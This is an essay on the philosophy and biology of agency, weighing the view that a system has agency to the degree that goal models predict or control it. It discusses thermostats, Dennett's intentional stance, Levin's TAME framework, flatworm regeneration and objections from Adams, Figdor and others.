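# Is agency in the system or in the observer? Objections to grading agency by the usefulness of goal models

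## How agency came to be graded by the usefulness of goal models

Agency is the capacity of a system to steer outcomes toward goals. People, dogs and crows plainly have it, but opinions differ on bacteria, plants, the cells of an embryo, chess programs and household gadgets. One influential view among biologists, philosophers and AI researchers is that agency comes in degrees, and that a system has more of it the more a description of its goals helps people predict and control it. The standard example is the thermostat. This view developed over about eighty years from wartime engineering, the philosophy of mind and, more recently, cell biology.

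An old-fashioned household thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the air warms or cools, and when it bends far enough one way or the other, it opens or closes the electrical contact that runs the furnace. Somebody who knows the stiffness of the strip, the position of the contact and the temperature of the air can predict what the device will do next without referring to a goal.

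The other, shorter description is that the thermostat keeps the room at 65 degrees Fahrenheit. From this alone, a person can predict that the furnace will run longer if someone opens a window in January. The description also stays true if an electrician swaps the metal strip for an electronic sensor, which would make most of the first description false. The computer scientist John McCarthy noted in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that thermostats have more in common in what they aim at and register than in their mechanisms. But if a mouse gnaws through the wire to the furnace, only the description by parts still gives the right prediction.

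### The cybernetic idea of a goal

Scientists had long distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to make a future state the cause of the events leading up to it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) offered a way around this problem. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper, a founding text of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

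Rosenblueth and colleagues studied an object's inputs and outputs and left its internal structure aside. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. The purposeful behaviour that interested them most depends on negative feedback, in which the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next. Their example is a target-seeking torpedo. The gap that steers it exists in the present, so the future does not act on it. A clock is not purposeful by this definition, even though people build it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way, because its movement does not tend toward a final condition.

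The torpedo steers by the target itself, and the 1943 definition does not require the object to store a target. Later writers usually have a stored target in mind, which the thermostat illustrates better. Let *r* be the temperature set on the dial, *y* the temperature the device measures, and *e* = *r* − *y* the error. McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when *e* rises to one degree, turns it off when *e* falls to minus one degree, and leaves the furnace as it is in between. The cybernetic notion of a goal consists of a stored target, a measured error and a corrective action, and an engineer could point to the part of the device responsible for each.

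Seen from outside, a goal-directed system has two marks, persistence and plasticity, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel described in 1977 and Okasha (2022) reviews in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Persistence means that the system keeps heading for the goal despite disturbances, because internal adjustments make up for them. Plasticity means that it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Nagel's example is the body's regulation of the water in the blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. But these marks are broad enough to include a marble in a bowl, which comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side it is released and rolls back after a nudge. To avoid attributing goals to marbles, Nagel added a requirement to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Okasha finds that requirement "somewhat obscure".

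The 1943 paper has two features that matter for later work: a scale of behaviour and a role for the observer. The scale ranks behaviour by how much prediction it takes. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both. The observer enters through the definition of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this phrase was vague, but insisted that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. They did not explain how both the definition and this claim could hold for a torpedo.

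### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett centred his account of agency on the interpreter. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies a person might use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

From the physical stance, the predictor applies the laws of nature to the machine's exact physical state. This would work in principle, but predicting a computer this way would be hopelessly laborious. From the design stance, the predictor ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will do what it was designed to do. Most people predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing whether there is a spring or a battery inside. The assumption fails when something breaks, and the predictor then has to use the physical stance.

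The intentional stance goes further and treats the system as a rational agent. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how the predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. The best chess machines of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the program, so an opponent could predict them better by working out the strongest move. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, applies the same treatment to a thermostat. On this treatment, the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65, and thought that closing the switch would get it there.

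In 1971 Dennett held that a thing was an intentional system only relative to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and he set aside whether it really had beliefs. Ten years later he said that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Applied to agency instead of belief, the claim is that being an agent consists in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

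Dennett saw that this standard might count everything as a rational agent. The lectern he was speaking from could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, and this description correctly predicts that it will stay put. He ruled the lectern out because the description predicts nothing the audience did not already expect. For people, animals and chess computers, by contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour. A goal model therefore has to improve on what an observer could predict without it.

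The thermostat remains on the scale, at the bottom. Dennett imagined giving it the ability to see when occupants are shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition ties its internal states more closely to heating this particular room, until they could hardly be about anything else. He found "no magic moment" on the way from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents its world. He also denied that this made belief subjective. Anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but he held that how well it would work is a perfectly objective fact, because the stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour.

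### The usefulness criterion

McCarthy, writing between Dennett's two papers, credited a thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He conceded that nobody needs this to understand a thermostat. But he added a second kind of use, arguing that ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine is worthwhile when it helps people understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or "how to repair or improve it". He had in mind the large programs that shared one computer among many users. If such a system does not run somebody's job, a technician can ask whether it "believes" that the user has just had a turn or has used up a quota, and can test those guesses with little knowledge of the code.

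The biologist Michael Levin brought the two uses together in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022). He proposes that experiments should settle how much agency a system has, by showing which kind of model lets an observer predict and control it most efficiently. Efficiency here is the ratio of prediction and control to the effort and knowledge the observer must put in. The framework, called TAME, arranges systems from clocks to people by their persuadability, meaning the kind of intervention that changes their behaviour most efficiently.

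The underlying rule, which this report calls the usefulness criterion, is that a system has agency to the degree that a goal model predicts or controls it better than rival descriptions do. A goal model is any description that assigns goals, and sometimes beliefs, to the system. Prediction and control are two different tests.

An observer can use a goal model to predict a system's behaviour just by watching the system. AI researchers have turned this predictive use into a formal definition, under which a decision is goal-directed to the extent that it can be predicted well by assuming that it optimises some quantity. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) quote this definition in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* in order to criticise it. Under the definition, a mouse that keeps moving toward the cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

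Control means changing what a system does through its goal, as people do when they turn a thermostat's dial without touching the strip or the contacts. Prediction and control don't always go together. A tenant can use a thermostat's goal to predict what it will do, even if a locked cover keeps the tenant from resetting it. A trainer with treats can get a dog to sit without knowing where it will run once it is off the lead. Success at control depends on what an observer can reach and do as well as on what the observer knows, so it depends more on the observer than prediction does.

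Levin presents his view as a variant of Dennett's, and the two wrote an essay together, *Cognition all the way down* (2020). But Dennett stressed that the success of the stance is objective, while Levin says that estimates of a system's agency are "observer-dependent (not absolute)". Both statements can be true if a model's usefulness to a given observer is an objective fact. A large part of the present dispute is about whether that much objectivity is enough.

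### Agency, cognition and consciousness

The literature often conflates agency, cognition and consciousness. Agency concerns steering toward goals. Cognition concerns the processing between perceiving and acting; Levin's definition stresses memory and anticipation, which let a system deal with more than the present moment, and the ability to generalise from instances. Consciousness is felt experience, meaning there is something it is like to be the system. A simple thermostat steers toward a set temperature, but it doesn't store past temperatures or predict future ones, so it has almost no cognition in Levin's sense. Its steering is also no evidence that it is conscious.

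Dennett left consciousness out of his definition. The intentional stance works on the chess computer whether or not the computer is conscious. Levin mostly sets the question aside too, although he holds that sentience is closely connected to goal-directed activity, and he uses "agency", "cognition", "intelligence" and "Self" for positions on what is more or less one continuum. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) lists stricter definitions, which require a first-person perspective or a system's ability to model its own activity. "Goal-directed" also has two senses. Okasha points out that in the study of animal behaviour it usually means that the animal acts from a mental representation of the goal, which is far more than Nagel's two marks require. Some disagreements over whether a plant or a cell is an agent are about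 which of these meanings the speaker intended.

### Three objections and three positions

The three main objections are nearly as old as the view. The philosopher John Searle raised early forms of them within a few paragraphs of *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in reply to McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. Searle was writing about belief and mind, and critics now make the same points about agency.

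One objection is that too many things count as agents. If a thermostat qualifies, the telephone, adding machine and light switch on Searle's list probably do too, and the word "agency" no longer separates the systems people wanted to understand from the rest.

Another objection is that the verdict depends on the observer, because a model's usefulness depends on the knowledge, tools and aims of the person using it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system, and so cannot be considered objective.

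The last objection is that a scale of agency with no lower limit leads to panpsychism, the view that mind or experience is present in the basic constituents of matter. If cells have a little agency, molecules may have a little less. Anyone who takes agency as a sign of mind will then conclude, in Searle's words, that "the mind is everywhere".

The dispute has three camps. Defenders of continuum accounts, such as Levin, hold that agency varies by degree with no sharp lower boundary. Sceptics hold that people now ascribe agency far too freely, and that a goal model can predict a system well even if the system has no agency. Defenders of threshold accounts hold that a system must meet fixed conditions before it has any agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), for instance, sets three conditions and reserves the word "agency" for systems that deliberate with the help of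 a model. Threshold theorists can accept that agency varies by degree above the threshold and still agree with sceptics that a thermostat has none.

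## The case for a continuum of agency

Biologists often write that antibodies seek their targets or that cells work out where they are, then add that this is only a manner of speaking. Levin and Dennett call such caution commendable but think it "has gone too far". They compare it to behaviourism, which kept psychologists from explaining people's actions by their beliefs, hopes and plans. They want biologists to treat cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas, even when these agents do not think. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020) quotes their essay's comparison of cells to "idiot savants", with amazing talents and no insight into them.

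On this account, cells and people differ in the scale of their goals. According to a passage reprinted in Mind Matters (2020), a single cell's goals are roughly the size of one cell, while tissues, brains and ant colonies can remember and pursue bigger ones. Levin later represented this scale as a cognitive light cone, the region of space and time within which a system can represent states and work to change them. A microbe follows whatever gradient is next to it. A rat can plan a little but can't care about what will happen in the next town in two months, whereas some people devote their lives to the future of the planet.

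TAME also grades systems by persuadability, and a system can rank high on one measure and low on the other. A thermostat large enough to regulate a planet would have an enormous goal, but we could still influence it only by changing its setting or wiring.

### From rewiring to argument

Levin marks four points on the persuadability axis. They differ in which methods can change the system's behavior and in how much an observer has to know about its internal workings.

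A mechanical clock sits at the low end of the continuum. Nobody can reward it or reason with it, so anyone who wants it to behave differently has to alter its hardware. That takes detailed knowledge of how the clock works.

Homeostatic circuits are further along the continuum. They hold some quantity near a stored value, as a thermostat does. An observer has to find out where the system stores its target and how to read and rewrite it, but does not have to specify how the system reaches the new target.

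A trainer does not even need to know how a trainable animal encodes its goals. The trainer supplies rewards and punishments, and the animal revises its own goals based on experience.

People are at the high end of the continuum, because a reason can change their plans and values. A few spoken words carry almost no energy, but they can change the course of someone's life because the listener treats them as information. A persuader needs a shared language and some idea of what the other person already believes, but doesn't need to know anything about neurons. Levin notes that this openness to reasons is also a weakness, since a sceptical or existential argument can leave a person depressed.

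Further along the axis, the observer needs less knowledge of the mechanism because the system does more on its own. Levin does not mean the axis as a ladder of evolutionary progress, and he thinks modern machines are moving up it. He also warns that "degree of cognition" is shorthand for a profile of capacities.

The warning matters because all four methods work on people. Surgeons rewire them, aspirin lowers the set point of a fever, and wages train them much as treats train dogs. Which method is most efficient depends on the behaviour someone wants to change. Aspirin works on a fever, where argument is useless, but no known drug will make a voter switch parties. A system's position on the axis therefore depends on the type of behaviour, and the question "how much agency does this system have?" is incomplete until someone specifies one. The position is still not a matter of opinion, because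 everyone who wants to lower a fever faces the same facts.

### Mice, pigeons and thermos flasks

Newton's laws are enough to predict how a ball will roll down a hill, but they are no practical help in predicting where a live mouse at the top will go. To predict the mouse's path, an observer needs a model of its goals and how it finds its way around.

Levin illustrates control with a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An engineer working from the bottom up would have to read the visual input from individual neurons, classify the videos, and then drive other neurons to make the bird walk to a button and peck it. Levin doubts that anyone alive today will see this done, but a trainer can already get the same behavior by rewarding the bird with grain. People trained animals for thousands of years while knowing nothing about brains. Levin thinks they could do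 this because they correctly identified animals as learners and left the hard computation to the animals.

The pigeon is also good evidence that persuadability has a basis in the system. The same trainer with the same grain could not train a brick, so the difference lies in the pigeon. But nobody in this dispute doubts that mice and pigeons are agents. These easy cases show how the usefulness criterion works, but not whether it gives the right answer for a tissue or a molecule.

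By this criterion, a system can also have no agency. A thermos flask keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, and in an old joke someone wonders how it knows which to do. Levin answers that it doesn't know, because no model of thermos cognition is more useful than basic thermodynamics for predicting the flask's behaviour or building a better one. He also considers it a mistake to credit thermostats with hopes and dreams, because doing so doesn't improve prediction or control. The opposite mistake is to treat a trainable system as clockwork and get stuck micromanaging its parts.

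It is therefore surprising that Levin also claims there is "no such thing as 'anthropomorphizing'". He means that humans have no unique essence that other things wholly lack, so nobody can mistakenly attribute such an essence to other things. He still allows mistakes of degree, and he makes an explicit exception for crediting simple systems with human-level cognition, which he calls rare and trivial. But this is exactly what most people mean by anthropomorphising, and Levin himself remarks that humans readily attribute agency to the things around them. His slogan is much stronger than his underlying position, which is that any attribution can be too high or too low, and that experiments should decide.

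### Evolution and hybrids

Levin's main argument that agency has no sharp lower boundary comes from ancestry. Suppose people have true preferences and their remote single-celled ancestors had none. If the boundary is sharp, somewhere in the line of descent a parent without preferences had a child who had them. This is hard to believe, because offspring differ only slightly from their parents. The same difficulty arises within a single life, because every person began as one cell and developed gradually.

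This is a good argument against a sharp line, but many real differences lack one. Latin gradually became Italian, and no generation of Latin-speaking parents raised children who spoke Italian, yet Cicero spoke no Italian at all. In the same way, agency could have arisen gradually after a long period in which there was none.

The lack of a sharp line does not by itself show that very simple systems have some agency, so Levin needs another premise. He holds that true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from primitive, minimal versions, and he proposes the homeostatic circuit as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. But the precursor of a trait need not be a lesser degree of that trait. Feathers, for example, evolved before flight, and feathered animals that never left the ground had no degree of flight. Homeostasis may well be a minimal form of goal pursuit, but the fact that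 goal pursuit evolved is not enough to show that it is.

Evolution has left gaps where the intermediate forms died out, and Levin argues that engineers can fill them. Researchers have already connected animal brains to robots, and a dish of cultured neurons has learned to control a flight simulator. Some patients steer wheelchairs through an interface that reads their brain activity. Levin extends the series to hybrids of every proportion, from a person who is 5 per cent robotics to a robot that is 5 per cent human brain cells. He asks how many living cells a robot would need before their "true" cognition spread to the whole machine. Any number would look arbitrary, and he concludes that no such threshold exists.

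The hybrids are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that living tissue by itself confers agency, but less so for a threshold theorist who cares about how the parts work together and not about their proportions. A smooth change in ingredients doesn't guarantee a smooth change in abilities. A radio that loses its components one at a time may keep playing through several removals and then stop altogether. Finding out whether agency behaves like that would require building a series of hybrids and testing each one, which is the kind of experiment Levin's own approach calls for.

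Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that the capacities behind agency vary by degree. They would equally support grading agency by memory, or by the number of routes a system can take to its goal, with no reference to an observer. The claim that usefulness is the right measure therefore needs separate support.

### Materials and origins

Levin also holds that agency does not require any particular material. The molecular components of brains are older than neurons, and living things were solving problems long before any of them had a brain. He does not think that a true agent has to be a product of natural selection either. Evolution modifies cells through a short-sighted search and has no particular tendency to favour complex cognition. If it could produce minds, he argues, engineers who can plan ahead should eventually do at least as well.

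Levin and the ethicist Resnik (2026) use the biological half of this argument to answer a critic who finds it odd to expect cognition in things without brains. Their two-part article, *Mind Everywhere*, is the fullest defence of TAME so far. They point out that bacterial biofilms, dense communities of bacteria on a surface, already use ion channels, electrical synapses and neurotransmitters for brain-like signalling. On their view, a nervous system is a faster version of something cells have been doing for billions of years.

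This reply removes a reason for ruling out cells in advance, but it is weaker as evidence that a particular group of cells has agency. Doorbells and computers both contain copper wire. If the material doesn't matter, then shared materials can't count for much either, so the argument has to rest on what a system does.

Levin and Resnik largely agree. They imagine a critic accusing them of mistaking complexity for intelligence, and reply that neither complexity nor the appearance of agency is a reason to attribute agency. They say an experimenter has to disturb the system and see whether it copes.

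In one such experiment, Levin's group made what he calls Picasso tadpoles, whose eyes, nostrils and jaws are in the wrong places. These organs normally move into new positions as a tadpole becomes a frog, and the experiment tested whether they follow fixed paths or move until they reach a fixed arrangement. Most of the tadpoles turned into largely normal frogs. The organs took unusual routes, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped once the face was normal. This is good evidence of persistence and plasticity in a tissue, because a fixed sequence of movements would have carried the misplaced organs to the wrong positions.

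### Morgan's canon and the cost of missing an agent

Many scientists would still hesitate to describe the tadpole's face as pursuing a goal, and Morgan's canon supports their caution. The canon, which the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s, forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. Levin treats the canon as part of a broader habit of attributing agency only when absolutely necessary and otherwise looking for mechanisms.

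He rejects this as a default for two reasons. First, he cites work by Cartmill to argue that the canon doesn't make explanations simpler in any useful way. This is plausible, since a single goal may replace a long list of separate reflexes. Second, he argues that the canon protects against only one kind of error. A researcher who never credits a system with agency it lacks will sometimes miss agency it has, which statisticians would call a Type 2 error. Levin and Resnik want researchers to avoid bias toward either the canon or animism, the belief that everything has a spirit.

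Levin still accepts a mild form of the canon, since he prefers a goal-free description when a goal model does no better. He denies that the thermos knows anything because a cognitive model of it has no advantage over thermodynamics. He objects to the stronger practice of preferring a mechanistic account even when it is hopelessly laborious, and of never running the experiment that might support a goal model.

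The losses he has in mind are partly practical. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* also quotes Levin and Dennett's complaint that bioengineers who treat cells "like dumb bricks" are limiting what they can do. Levin's example at the molecular scale is the gene regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off. In simulations, these networks can change their behaviour through several kinds of learning, without the changes to genes or connections that biologists usually assume are necessary. One kind is association, in which a network comes to respond to a neutral stimulus after receiving it together with an effective one. If real cells do the same, doctors might be able to time doses of a drug so that the body does not get used to it.

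Flatworms provide a case beyond simulation. A piece cut from the middle of a planarian, a small flatworm, normally grows one head and one tail. A pattern of electrical voltages in the tissue marks where a head belongs, and experimenters can change the pattern with drugs that act on ion channels. The treated worm still looks normal, with one head, but if someone cuts it, the middle piece grows two heads. If experimenters cut these two-headed worms again in plain water, the pieces keep growing two heads, although their genes have not changed. A different electrical treatment restores the original form. Levin compares this to resetting a thermostat without rewiring it. The comparison is close because the altered pattern corresponds to what the worm will build after an injury, not to its present shape.

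The same facts also fit a description without goals. A network of cells with two stable voltage patterns, like a light switch with two positions, would keep whichever pattern it was put into. Levin and Resnik argue that reducing such networks to electrical connections would be like denying that computer algorithms exist and using only the equations for electric current. This is a fair objection to explaining a worm molecule by molecule, but the switch is also a high-level description, and a much more serious rival to the goal model than chemistry is.

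Levin and Resnik also answer that the goal model led to the discoveries. Biologists can reconcile the results with molecular biology afterwards, but knowing the molecules was not enough to make those discoveries. Levin and Resnik add that the approach is efficient. In one experiment, a treatment during the first 24 hours set off a year and a half of regrowth in a frog's leg, and the experimenters didn't have to direct the individual cells.

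A model's fruitfulness is a good reason to try it but a weaker reason to believe it. Kepler found a true law of planetary motion while looking for musical harmonies in the heavens, and astronomers kept the law but dropped the harmonies. Bourrat and Barron (2026) reach a similarly limited verdict on explanations by goals in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They find that these explanations can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but risk leaving things out.

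Levin and Resnik don't accept this gap between trying and believing. They hold that cognitive terms legitimately apply wherever using them leads to progress and new discoveries. The argument from missed methods is therefore most persuasive to people who already accept the usefulness criterion, since others can use the experiments without accepting that the cognitive terms apply.

Misjudging unfamiliar systems could also lead people to mistreat a being that matters. Laboratories now make synthetic living machines and organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown to resemble an organ. Levin and Resnik warn against judging what people owe such things by whether they resemble a human brain, or by whether they have eyes and can move. However, a tissue's ability to learn from a stimulus does not settle whether it can suffer, and they say they have no clear view of how or why experience arises.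 Their warning is a reason to investigate unfamiliar systems carefully, but it doesn't raise the probability that any of them is an agent.

### A floor under the scale

Levin and Resnik list 26 characteristics associated with intelligence, from persistence and learning to metacognition and morality. They treat goal-directedness as a family resemblance, in which members share overlapping features without all meeting a single definition. But they also require a system to have at least persistence and plasticity, and they count having a changeable goal as one sign of plasticity. This minimum includes a thermostat but excludes a piece of granite. It brings their view closer to threshold accounts than Levin's talk of "no bright line" suggests, and it is hard to reconcile with his 2022 remark that minimal goal-directedness permeates physics.

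They then concede that biologists shouldn't give up explanations that already work, and that some low-level cases such as homeostasis might be best explained "with no mention of agency or intelligence". Homeostasis is what a thermostat does. If a goal-free account explains homeostasis best, then the thermostat has no agency by the usefulness criterion, even though it meets their minimum conditions. But the goal model is still more useful to a tenant turning up the dial. Under this criterion, whether the thermostat has agency therefore depends on whether the task is to explain it or to control it.

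## The case that agency is being ascribed too freely

Suppose a botanist reports that a root decided to turn away from salty soil. A sceptic could call the report false, because nothing that happened in the root was a decision, or empty, because the botanist would have said "decided" whatever the root did. A milder objection is that the report may be true in some weak sense, but "decided" adds nothing once we know how the root's cells sense salt. Critics of Levin and his allies often conflate these objections, even though the three have very different consequences for the usefulness criterion.

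### Borrowed words

The philosopher Fred Adams thinks that reports like the botanist's are false if meant literally. In *Cognition wars* (2018), he argues that biologists who write that plants and bacteria learn, decide or choose are using these words in a new sense, different from the one in which Anna chooses water instead of beer (an example from Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's *Are plants cognitive?*). The danger is equivocation. A researcher might show that a cell responds less to a stimulus after repeated exposure and call this learning. Readers may then credit the cell with everything else that learning involves in a person, which the experiment did not show.

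Adams compares plants to an automatic garage door, which stops closing when a sensor detects something large in the way. Some plants fold their leaves when the temperature drops and open them when it rises. Information about the surroundings controls both the leaves and the door, and Adams concludes that the plant doesn't think any more than the door does.

He holds that real cognition uses representations that stand for something, present it under a particular aspect, and can misrepresent it.

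Adams illustrates the second feature, which is the least familiar, with a warming room, an example Sims recounts in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. Anyone who senses the room getting warmer also senses the rising average energy of the air molecules, because they are the same thing. But a person can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature but cannot separate these two descriptions of the change.

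Misrepresentation requires a state that can be false, as the sentence "the house is on fire" can be. Smoke is a sign of fire, but it can't be false. Adams finds no states in plants or bacteria that are true or false of things outside them.

These are conditions on cognition, so someone could accept them all and still say that a bacterium steers toward sugar. They count most directly against goal models that include beliefs, such as McCarthy's thermostat that believes the room is too cold. But another of Adams's points applies to any goal model. He calls the intentional stance "perfectly harmless" as a heuristic or metaphor and objects only when people intend the ascriptions to be true, so a low score for plants would not satisfy him. If he is right, a system could be easiest to predict as a believer and still believe nothing. That would refute the usefulness criterion for cognition, and a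 parallel case would refute it for agency.

For this objection, Adams needs a standard of cognition that doesn't depend on prediction. He uses his three features as that standard and defends them by appealing to what cognitive scientists study. Sims replies that they also study many other things. For example, they study how a baseball outfielder can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball holds a steady position in view, without thinking about its trajectory.

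Sims accepts that cognition requires states that are about something, but thinks this "aboutness" comes in degrees, with yeast cells at the weak end. Some strains start building the machinery to digest galactose, a second-choice sugar, when their glucose is falling but has not yet run out, so they use energy now to prepare for a later shortage. This is a reasonable candidate for a very simple representation of the future. It even allows for a kind of mistake, since someone could add more glucose after the cells had built the machinery. However, Sims excludes ordinary feedback loops even from the weak end, so this reply supports the case for yeast but not for the thermostat.

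Segundo-Ortin and Calvo accuse Adams of confusing what needs explaining with what explains it. The leaves of the mallow *Lavatera cretica* turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for several days without sunlight. Adams agrees that anticipating events sounds like a cognitive capacity, but says it counts as one only if the mechanism involves representations of the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo answer that whether the plant anticipates sunrise is a separate question from how it does so. They say that requiring representations for anticipation assumes that theories that explain cognition without representations are wrong.

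Segundo-Ortin and Calvo are right that Adams can't just assume this. But an alarm clock set for dawn also acts ahead of time, so we can't conclude from the behaviour alone that the plant anticipates anything in a sense that matters. They also accept that some apparently flexible plant behaviour may come from simple rules, as when salt overrides a root's response to gravity.

Some ascriptions of agency are false simply because the behaviour doesn't occur. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, cite a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, which found that reports of associative learning in single-celled organisms have clear limits and that some do not replicate. If a microbe can't learn to associate two stimuli, a model that includes such learning will predict badly and rightly score lower on the criterion.

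### The flatworm's stored pattern

Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that growing bodies have all three of Adams's features in a basic form. Their main example is a one-headed planarian with a voltage pattern for two heads. They treat the pattern as a representation of a body the worm does not have, because the pattern guides regrowth after an injury and the cells stop once they have built that body.

This is a good answer to the charge that simple living things only react to what is in front of them. A garage-door sensor has nothing like it, but a thermostat does, because a dial set to 65 in a cold room also corresponds to a state that does not yet exist. So does a knitting pattern in a drawer. All of these work as instructions, which can succeed or fail but can't be true or false. When a worm with a two-headed pattern grows two heads, its cells have followed the pattern correctly. A biologist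 may call the result wrong because planarians normally have one head, but that standard comes from the species, not the pattern.

Chis-Ciure and Levin have a better case for misrepresentation in tissues that misread a pattern or stimulus and build abnormal anatomy. Something does seem to go wrong between the signal and the cells' response. But a dirty sensor also makes a garage door do the wrong thing, so they would still have to distinguish a misreading from a breakdown.

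As evidence of representation under an aspect, they point out that the electrical patterns are arbitrary. A sparse pattern of voltages does not contain the forces that shape a head, and it works only because the cells respond to it in a shared way. But Adams's example requires two ways of representing one thing, so that a system can use one without the other, and arbitrariness alone doesn't show that the cells have them. Words are arbitrary too, yet "dog" and "chien" can express exactly the same thought. An experimenter might look for two patterns that specify the same anatomy but that the cells treat differently.

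The flatworm therefore meets Adams's first condition, at least weakly, but doesn't clearly meet the other two. It is stronger evidence of agency than of cognition, because steering requires a target and the worm has one that experimenters can change.

### Tusks and teeth

Even if bacteria and people both make decisions, they may not share an ability. Figdor (2022) argues in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* that researchers who ascribe cognition across the living world have ignored how biologists decide when two species have the same trait.

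Similar performance is a poor guide to whether two traits are the same. Biologists distinguish a phenotype, the form a trait takes in a particular organism, from a character, an evolved unit that different species can share. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk are the same character, though they look nothing alike and have different uses. Flies and mammals both see with their eyes, and a gene inherited from a common ancestor plays a key role in the development of both kinds of eye, but biologists do not count the eyes themselves as one inherited character.

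Research on basal cognition, which looks for cognitive abilities in all living things, often ascribes those abilities based on performance. One definition of decision making that Figdor quotes requires only that an organism combine information from several sources and act on it, typically toward some goal. She calls this "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions" untenable. If bacteria, plants and people literally share one evolved ability to decide, it must have remained the same ability through the origin of complex cells and multicellular bodies. Figdor finds it highly implausible that an ability could be so independent of bodily structure. She does not conclude that basal cognition is false, but she suggests that researchers could work backwards from better-understood abilities and might find that cognition appeared only during or after the Cambrian explosion, when many major animal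 groups arose.

Figdor objects just as strongly to using human thought as the standard for other species. She notes that nobody judges other skulls by how far they fall short of a cat's. Adams's conditions are open to the same objection, because he draws them from human concepts and beliefs.

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that ascribing cognition to a system means claiming that certain tools, from cybernetics to psychoanalysis, work on it. They describe such claims as observer-relative and judge them by whether they lead to more new research than conventional descriptions do. This avoids Figdor's charge, because the same tool can work on two unrelated things. Bats and aeroplanes both fly, and an engineer can compare them without assuming they inherited flight from a common ancestor.

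Figdor distinguishes a cybernetic version of basal cognition, which she associates with Levin and Dennett, from an evolutionary version, and aims her argument at the evolutionary one. In a later article, *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (2024), she treats human, cybernetic and evolutionary conceptions of cognition as the basis of three valid research programmes.

Her objection therefore does not undermine the usefulness criterion, and a bacterium's score does not change with its ancestry. But it does create a problem for Levin's argument from evolution, which depends on human goals having descended from the simpler goals of single cells. The success of the same tools on cells and people is not enough to establish that descent.

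### Goals assigned after the event

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) make the broadest objection in *Biological agency*. They mainly criticize biologists and philosophers who hold that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They ask what agency adds to familiar biological cases, and present no new experiments.

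One of DiFrisco and Gawne's objections is that some goal can be made to fit any behaviour. If a stem cell turns into a muscle cell, an observer can say that this was its goal, and if the cell dies instead, the observer can say that its goal was death. Requiring persistence and plasticity doesn't solve the problem, since multicellular organisms tend toward death from many starting points and despite disturbances. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that ascribing a goal explains nothing unless there is evidence for the goal other than the outcome.

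They think people can meet this requirement by reporting their goals, but that most other organisms can meet it only through natural selection. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. Males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. The behaviour looks self-destructive to a human observer, and only counting offspring can show whether it is adaptive. Selection can also explain mistakes. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because shiny horizontal surfaces used to be a reliable sign of water.

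The biologist Sonia Sultan, one of the researchers DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, rejects this account of her view. She told Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that agency is the physical outcome of natural processes, involves no conscious desire and can be tested empirically. She and her colleagues define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or maintains through adaptive responses. DiFrisco and Gawne ask what "adaptive" means. If it refers to natural selection, they see nothing new in the definition, and if it doesn't, they see no way to tell which responses qualify.

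The charge of emptiness is strongest against the idea that an organism "as a whole" controls its parts. Experimenters can warm a yeast cell or remove one of its proteins, but they can't disturb the whole cell while leaving all its parts alone. They therefore can't separate the influence of the whole from that of the parts.

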